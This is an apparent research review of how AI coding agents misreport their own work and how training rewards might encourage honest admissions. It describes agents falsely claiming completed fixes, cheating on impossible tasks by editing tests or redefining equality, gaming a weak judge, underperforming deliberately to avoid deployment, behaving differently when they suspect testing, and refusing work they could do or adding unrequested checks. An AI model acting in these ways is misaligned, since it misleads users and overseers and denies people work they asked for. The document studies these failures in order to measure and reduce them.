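In one false alarm, an agent said that installing some packages had created a particular file, as the install command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. If training penalised such claims, agents might also learn to run needless checks or to report less of what they had done.

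Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any report score on three versions of a report about the same work. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. The overstated version claims all seven, the accurate version lists the places it updated and names the one it missed, and the over-hedged version withdraws the whole claim. All three should get the same score for the task but different scores for the report. A reward that only counted false claims would fail this test, because it would score the over-hedged report as highly as the accurate one.

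### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

The larger study by Tang and colleagues covers 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, across 1,639 software projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed almost half of these for lack of evidence and left 16,118. Two researchers reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

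Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. It was the third most common problem, behind ignoring an explicit instruction and misreading what the developer wanted. Typically, the agent said an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it had not.

That percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't directly measure how often agents report falsely. The 3,640 episodes are about one for every six sessions, although some sessions have several. The count excludes problems that developers fixed themselves without mentioning them.

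Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints of all kinds became less frequent per user message, while the share about inaccurate reporting rose. Yang and colleagues cite the larger share as evidence that the problem is growing, but the rate of false reports could have fallen.

A change in the tools people used may also explain part of the rise. Inaccurate reporting made up 20.36% of complaints about agents built into code editors and 26.66% of those about command-line agents. Command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, which would raise the overall share even if neither kind of agent changed. When Tang and colleagues looked at each kind separately, the rise was no longer statistically significant.

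Inaccurate reporting made up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents than about editor agents, but developers complained about it less often per message. Developers made about 13 complaints of all kinds per hundred messages to editor agents and 5 per hundred to command-line agents. Given the shares above, roughly 2.7 complaints per hundred messages were about inaccurate reporting for editor agents and 1.4 for command-line agents. But each message to a command-line agent tends to set off more work, so this doesn't show that those agents are more honest.

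### Completion claims and admissions in AgentSWE

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark in which coding agents create or improve other agents to a written specification. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the tasks that involved creating an agent from scratch or raising an existing agent's score, they compared each model's final report with its log, its files and the feedback it had received.

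They counted a report as contradicted only if those records showed that it was wrong. Failing the benchmark's hidden tests afterwards was not enough.

| What the final report said | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| The work was complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work was partly complete or had failed | 21 | 0 |

If contradictions were unrelated to what the agent reported, all nine would fall among the completion claims only about 1.6% of the time. The pattern supports treating admissions of failure as more credible than claims of success, whereas Advani's judges scored them the opposite way.

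However, an admission that the work was "only partly complete" was nearly always true on these tasks, because the 50 agents that the models built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden tests. The audit also didn't check whether the models could have done more, so some of the 21 admissions may have come from models that gave up too early.

The count of nine misleading reports is also conservative. Only three of the 50 created agents scored above 50, but 23 reports claimed completion, so at least 20 of those claims were about agents that scored 50 or less. The models may not have known that their agents scored this low, because they could try them on only two example cases. But the specification stated the requirements that the hidden cases tested.

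The contradicted reports had several causes. In four of the six reports about newly created agents, the model vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, said its program produced the required output on both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 already had evidence against its report, so another check would not have helped. It called its research agent complete and validated, with every citation in order, one round after the grader had given both example cases a score of 5 and found no matching citations.

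A third set of tasks involved adding features to existing agents. Wang and colleagues checked what the modified agents said when they ran. In 13 of 33 cases, the agent reported at least one outcome that its own records contradicted. One agent said it had applied a change exactly once when it had not applied it at all.

### What Anthropic tests before release

In these studies, the models report on their own work, so a model that codes better has fewer failures to report. Giving every model the same work to describe avoids this problem. According to a secondhand account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave the model a prewritten log of a coding session with several failures a user would probably miss, such as failed tests and missing features. It then asked the model an open-ended question about the work. The model reportedly failed to disclose the problems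 3.7% of the time.

This figure can't be compared with the 37% from SWE-chat because Anthropic counted failures to mention planted problems, while Yang and colleagues counted reports with any unsupported claim. In Anthropic's test, the model was also describing work it had not done itself.

Those conditions may affect the result. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, rates of false claims about fixes measured before release will be too low.

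### Refusals that nobody counts

There is much less evidence on evasive refusal. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues estimate how often agents decline work they could have done.

Tang and colleagues describe one agent that refused to use an available language model, apparently because its own knowledge was out of date. Another declined to take a screenshot although it had access to Playwright, a tool that can take one. Both are among roughly 300 episodes in which an agent's habits overrode an explicit instruction. That figure isn't a count of refusals, because it also includes agents that added unwanted checks to simple scripts, and other groups of episodes may contain refusals too.

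User complaints probably reveal a smaller share of evasive refusals than of false claims of success. Users will often discover that a fix didn't work when they run the software, but if an agent gives a plausible "I can't do that here", they may do the job by hand and leave no objection in the log.

Researchers would also need to know whether the agent could have done the task. Che and colleagues tested this by forcing a model to answer, but Yang and colleagues say that nobody can restore the original working environments from the SWE-chat logs. Researchers could still count the tasks that an agent declined and then completed after the user insisted. This would give a minimum number of tasks that the agent declined but could have done, because it would leave out cases where the user gave up.

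Several of Anthropic's published findings sound relevant but concern other behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model rarely refused benign requests, but the evaluations tested safety and harmlessness, not difficult work. Anthropic also reports that monitoring of internal use of Claude Opus 5 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but an evasive refusal can be unintentional.

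The same summary says that Opus 5 surprisingly often gave a confident answer when it was unsure. Training that rewards a guess over "I don't know" would likely have this effect, though the behavior could have other causes.

Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its alignment tests now include impossible tasks. These are a good way to catch false claims of success, because any claim to have finished one must be false. Catching evasive refusals requires hard tasks that the model sometimes solves, because declining an impossible task is the right response.

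AgentSWE has one possible example of a model giving up early. Qwen3.6 submitted nothing on any of the ten tasks that involved adding features, and typically ended its session right after writing a plan. But it had little chance of succeeding, since its best average on any task was 6 out of 100 when Wang and colleagues had it attempt three of them three times each. It also didn't write that it was declining, so a user would have received neither the work nor an explanation.

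### Reward, missing checks or plain error?

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the false reports, because rewards tend to favour working code and answers that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues repeat the suggestion. Neither study of coding sessions tests it, but it is plausible, given that judges score honest failures below false successes and that the simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to add assurances of success.

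The logs contain little information about causes. Tang and colleagues' labelling model could not determine a cause for about 48% of the inaccurate reports. Its other labels include acting too soon, losing track of earlier messages and failing to follow an instruction. None refers to training, so even if the model had assigned a cause to every report, the labels would not show whether a reward had encouraged the behaviour.

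Missing checks explain many of the individual cases. The agent that repaired the database code could have restarted the server before claiming success, and GPT-5.6 Sol could have run its final file. Reward could still be the underlying cause. A reward for working code encourages an agent to run checks that might lead to a fix. Once the agent has no more fixes to try, another check can only show that the code still fails, and the agent has no reason to run it if the reward doesn't depend on what it reports.

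If agents were simply making mistakes, some should also report failure when they had succeeded. All the errors in AgentSWE were false claims of success, which counts against this explanation, but agents completed so few tasks that they had hardly any chance to make the opposite mistake. SWE-chat has a similar bias, because users have less reason to object when work turns out better than the agent said. A fair test would include about as many successes as failures and count errors of both kinds.

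Even a clear bias towards claiming success would not prove that reward caused it. People usually write up a software change after it works, so a model could learn the same bias from the text it was trained to imitate.

Researchers could separate these explanations with controlled comparisons.

- **Missing checks.** They could stop an agent just before it writes its report and, in half of the runs, show it the output of a test that its work fails. If the false claims disappear, the agent lacked the information. If they persist, it had the information and disregarded it, as Qwen3.6 did.
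- **Training stage.** They could take copies of a model from before and after reinforcement learning and have both report on the same finished sessions. With the work held fixed, an increase in false claims would have to come from how the model reports.
- **Reward.** They could train two copies from the same starting point, one rewarded only for the outcome of the task and the other also penalised for false claims about it. A difference between them would meet the usual test for reward hacking, which is whether the behaviour changes with the reward.

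Wang and colleagues came close to the first comparison when they told some models to write extra test cases and run their agents from start to finish. On a scientific PDF translation task, the average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between runs. On a slide-making task, it barely changed. They report the effect on scores but not on how often the models made false claims, so the experiment does not identify the cause.

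The public logs don't allow the second comparison, because more than two thirds of Tang and colleagues' sessions come from a source that doesn't record which model was used, and nearly all the rest used Claude models. Developers have saved copies of their models from before reinforcement learning, and could make the comparison by running Anthropic's test with prewritten sessions, unchanged, on one of those copies and on the finished model.

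The third comparison requires new training. Yang and colleagues propose keeping the tasks the same and giving the model feedback on individual claims in its reports. They point out that researchers would also have to show that agents trained this way still get as much work done, since an agent can avoid false claims by attempting less.

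## Training experiments that reward honest admissions

If a reward depends only on whether a task succeeded, a failed attempt earns the same whether the model admits the failure or claims success. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, show that such a reward leaves honest admissions largely to chance. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already admitted about 68% of its failures on Countdown number puzzles, and trained it with GRPO in 20 separate runs, rewarding only right answers. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. That share was higher than the starting model's in ten runs and lower in the other ten.

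Tiny differences in training can greatly change how often a model admits failure. When Feng and colleagues kept the data and random seed fixed and changed only how the software split up its arithmetic, the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. A researcher who compares one run that rewards admissions with one that doesn't could therefore see a large difference that the reward didn't cause. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same spread, so not every model has this problem.

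GRPO can also discourage admissions by accident. It gives every token in a reply the same advantage, and a failed reply scores below the average of any group that contains a success. Training therefore makes an admission at the end of that reply less likely, along with the faulty reasoning before it. When Feng and colleagues shielded admissions from this effect in three pairs of runs, the share of admitted failures rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding makes runs more alike.

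In tests on code, directly rewarding admissions increased or restored failure reports while the model still produced some, but could not bring them back once they had disappeared from the model's samples. Feng and colleagues also tried a KL penalty that applies only to failed answers. In 19 pairs of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14% and raised the share of puzzles solved by about 7 percentage points. It made runs on the smaller model more consistent but somewhat less accurate. Because the penalty preserves the model's existing habit, it is useful only if the model already reports failures honestly.

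### Rewarding a reason that a grader can check

*Abstain-R1* rewards a model for declining a question that has no answer, and gives a larger reward if the model also correctly identifies what is missing. One example asks for x² + y but never defines y. A model that replies "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus another 0.7 if it explains that y is undefined. A wrong explanation earns nothing extra. On questions that do have an answer, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" −1. These figures leave out a separate point that replies can earn for correct formatting.

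The training questions come from a collection that pairs solvable maths problems with unsolvable versions. This pairing removes the incentive to refuse every question, as the total reward for a pair shows. Here *p* is the model's chance of solving the solvable version.

| What the model does | Solvable version | Unsolvable version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines both with a stock reply | −1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
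| Answers both | p | 0 | p |
| Answers the solvable one and explains what the other lacks | p | 1 | 1 + p |

Even a model that never solves anything does better by answering both versions of a problem than by declining both. Pairing also removes shortcuts. If the unsolvable questions were all about medicine, a model could earn the reward by declining medical questions. Two versions of one problem share their topic and most of their wording, so the model has to find the detail that differs, which it also needs for its explanation.

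*Abstain-R1* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate worked examples, then trained it further with GRPO. The table shows how the resulting model and several variants did on about 2,900 test questions from maths, medicine, ethics and other subjects. The last column counts only refusals that correctly named what was missing.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and explained |
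|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
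| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The full method clearly works on unanswerable questions, but the reward for explanations accounts for only about 5 points of the last column. Most of the skill came from imitation. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning taught the model to decline but rarely to say why, presumably because the model produced too few good explanations to reinforce. Putting five examples in the prompt achieved much of the gain without any training.

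The penalty for declining answerable questions matters more, because without it "I don't know" never scores lower than a wrong answer. When trained without this penalty, the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have attempted.

*Abstain-R1* concludes that its method preserves performance on answerable questions, because the trained model beats the untrained one. The variant trained without unanswerable questions is a tougher comparison. Its accuracy was 10 points higher than the full model's, and it refused almost nothing. If the two models are otherwise similar, about half of the full model's extra refusals were evasive, because it could have answered those questions.

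The grader is another weak point. During training, a small language model compared each explanation with a reference, and a stronger model, o4-mini, later checked a sample of its decisions. On the maths collection used for training, the small grader was very strict, rejecting 94 of the 153 explanations that o4-mini accepted and accepting only 2 of the 21 that o4-mini rejected. On the rest of the sample, which covers eight subjects, the published counts imply that it accepted 60 of the 158 explanations that o4-mini rejected. Training with this grader on those subjects would therefore often give full reward to wrong explanations.

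A program can check some reasons more reliably. In the logic task that Bottman and Oblomkov used, a model could claim that a conclusion did not follow from the given facts and rules, and support the claim by listing everything that did follow. A program checked the list. The model could instead answer that the conclusion did follow, which earned a smaller, fixed reward and required no proof. For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a "lottery" that rewarded the claim at random, as often on average as the checker would have at the start of training.

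In nine matched pairs of runs, the unproved answer started with a slightly or clearly higher expected reward. All nine lottery runs ended up giving that answer almost every time, while five of the nine runs with the checker stayed mostly honest or recovered. In the runs closest to break-even, training with the checker raised the share of valid proofs from 77% to about 86%, enough to give the honest claim a higher expected reward than the unproved answer. Rewarding only the admissions that pass a check therefore gives the model a reason to get better at justifying them, which a lottery with the same average reward rate does not. Honest abstentions on hard but solvable problems still need a reward tied to the model's measured ability, because these problems have no missing detail for the model to name.

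### An honest way out of an impossible task

Coding agents also face unsolvable tasks, such as when a test contradicts the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in existing benchmarks. One version adds a check that contradicts an existing one, so the same call has to return both 4 and 5, and an agent can pass only by cheating.

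The prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Agents cheated by editing the tests, writing code that recognised a particular test, or redefining "equals" so that any comparison came out true. On 349 altered software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed the tests for 54%, o3 for 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 for 50%.

On short programming problems, the instruction to stop greatly reduced cheating. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time when instructed only to write the function and leave the tests alone. When they were instructed to stop, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. On the software bugs, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. One likely reason is that the agents could not stop, because after each failed submission the software listed the failed tests and prompted another attempt.

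Zhong and colleagues then let the agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Having less time to cheat when a run ends early can't explain most of the drop, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models in the study only from 33% to 38%.

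Nobody trained these models to use the flag, and using it earned no reward. They solved slightly fewer of the original tasks when they could flag a task, so some flags were probably evasive. Evasive flags could become more common if training rewarded flagging, since flagging a task is much easier than fixing a bug. But each altered task has a solvable original, so a trainer could use the same pairing as *Abstain-R1*, rewarding a flag on the altered task and penalising it on the original.

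Without such pairs, a benchmark can reward agents for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark in Advani's study. In one airline task, a customer asks for a refund on a ticket that may not be refundable. The agent should look up the booking and deny the request. The scoring program checks only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that never opened the booking also passes.

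If a developer used that check as a reward, an agent that said "I'm unable to do that" to every customer would receive full reward on those tasks. If the developer added a twin task with a refundable ticket and gave credit only for getting both right, the do-nothing agent would score zero on the pair. The program could also require the agent to state a specific reason for refusing. The reason has to be specific because an agent can pass some τ-bench tasks that require a short text, such as "4", by sending the customer all the data it can find. At a minimum, developers should run a do-nothing agent on a benchmark before they train on it.

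### Separate pay for the report

A model gets less reward for admitting failure if a judge would have believed a false claim of success. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this penalty. After the model has answered, it is prompted for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties.

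A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score never changes the reward for the answer. A model that has tricked the grader therefore keeps its reward for the answer and receives more for admitting the trick.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a quarter of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 18% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says most of the missed cases came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed a mistake.

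That limits what confessions can do about false claims of success. Many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues found came from missing checks, and an agent that wrongly believes its fix works doesn't know there is a failure to admit.

A model could also learn to fool the grader that scores its confessions. OpenAI tested this by training a model against a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length. The judge became worse at spotting broken instructions in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly every case where it had broken an instruction.

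In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this can happen. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can simply show how the trick worked. Honesty earns more reward as long as the grader accepts the true account more often than it would accept the denial.

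By the same reasoning, confessions should fail when a fault is hard to find and hard to explain. If the grader accepts a denial 98% of the time and a true account of a subtle flaw 90% of the time, the denial earns more reward on average. A model might also admit a few trivial faults and leave out the serious one. The letter test doesn't show whether these failures occur, because its fault is easy to confirm once someone points it out.

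No published test measures whether models confess to an evasive refusal. The nearest is a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model learns that scoring above 50% will prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues found that confessions generally became more explicit about bad behaviour after training, but on this test they appeared to get worse. In most of the cases counted as misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. If a model admits that it didn't solve a problem but omits that it could have, a trainer can't tell evasion from honest abstention.

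Confessions also don't stop a model from misleading its user. A coding agent could still write "Fixed" in its answer and admit only in the confession that the program crashes, so someone has to request the confession and read it. Because the same model produces both outputs, training one could in principle affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its ordinary work.

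### How often false claims have to be caught

When the answer and the report share one reward, the incentive to admit failure depends on how often the grader catches false claims. Suppose a real success earns 1, an honest failure earns 0.2, a false claim that the grader catches earns −1, and one that it misses earns 1. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims, a model that has failed can expect

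false claim = (1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

Admitting the failure earns 0.2, so it has the higher expected reward only if *d* is above 40%. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested, which were language models reading records of agents' work, would exceed that threshold, in some cases barely. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems and 42% to 65% on the software bugs. The best of Advani's judges would fall short, since it caught only 13% of false successes.

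A larger penalty can make up for a poor grader. If a caught false claim costs *L* points and an honest failure earns *a*, admission pays better when

d > (1 − a) / (1 + L)

With a = 0.2, the penalty would have to be more than about 5 if the grader catches 13% of false claims. If it catches 87%, as FaithDetector did on individual claims, withholding the reward would be enough.

Graders also flag some honest successes, and a larger penalty means the model loses more points each time this happens. The next table assumes that the grader wrongly flags 5% of honest successes. The last column shows how likely an attempt must be to succeed before it scores higher on average than giving up at once, which scores 0.2 points. It assumes that the model loses 0.1 points for the effort of an attempt and would report the result honestly.

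| Penalty for a caught false claim | Share of false claims the grader must catch | Average reward for an honest success | Chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.90 | 14% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.80 | 17% |
| 7 | 10% | 0.60 | 25% |
| 15 | 5% | 0.20 | Never |

In the last row, a real success earns no more than an admission of failure, so the reward meant for honest failure now rewards evasive refusal. For honest reports of both success and failure to earn more than the alternative, (1 − a) / (1 + L) must be higher than the rate of false alarms and lower than the rate of detection. If a grader flags true claims of success as often as false ones, no penalty can satisfy this condition.

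A large penalty also affects models that aren't sure whether they succeeded. Suppose an agent is 80% confident in a fix, and the grader catches half of all false claims and flags 5% of true ones. With a penalty of 1, claiming success earns 0.72 on average. With a penalty of 7, it earns −0.12, so the agent scores better by saying it failed, even though the fix probably works. The penalty encourages the agent to run another test if an easy one would settle the question, and to hedge needlessly if not.

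GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose that in a group of eight failed attempts, four falsely claim success and four admit failure, and the grader catches 10% of false claims. In about two thirds of such groups, it catches none of the four. The false claims then get an advantage of +1 and the admissions −1, regardless of the penalty's size. In the other groups, a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the penalty's effect. At a penalty of 7, false claims and admissions should earn the same average reward before the division, but after it the false claims have an average advantage of about +0.56. For this mix, no penalty is large enough to make admissions the better choice unless the grader catches at least about a quarter of false claims. A trainer who relies on rare but heavy penalties should therefore omit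 the division.

Raising the reward for admissions instead of the penalty can make models accept fewer correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to say whether a program was correct. A model received a fixed reward for calling the program correct, without any check, and was rewarded for calling it buggy only if it gave an input on which the program failed. Before training, the models accepted 80% and 74% of correct programs. When trying to show a bug in a faulty program initially earned twice as much on average as calling it correct, these rates were 79% and 78% after 100 steps. When it earned three times as much, they fell to 45% and 52%.

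A false bug report earned nothing, so the models lost reward on every correct program they rejected. Training on the buggy programs had made the word "buggy" more likely everywhere, and training on the correct programs did not lower that likelihood enough. Each result comes from a single run per model, but Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from measurements taken before training that the change would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. A trainer who rewards admissions of failure should therefore track how often the model reports failure on work that succeeded.
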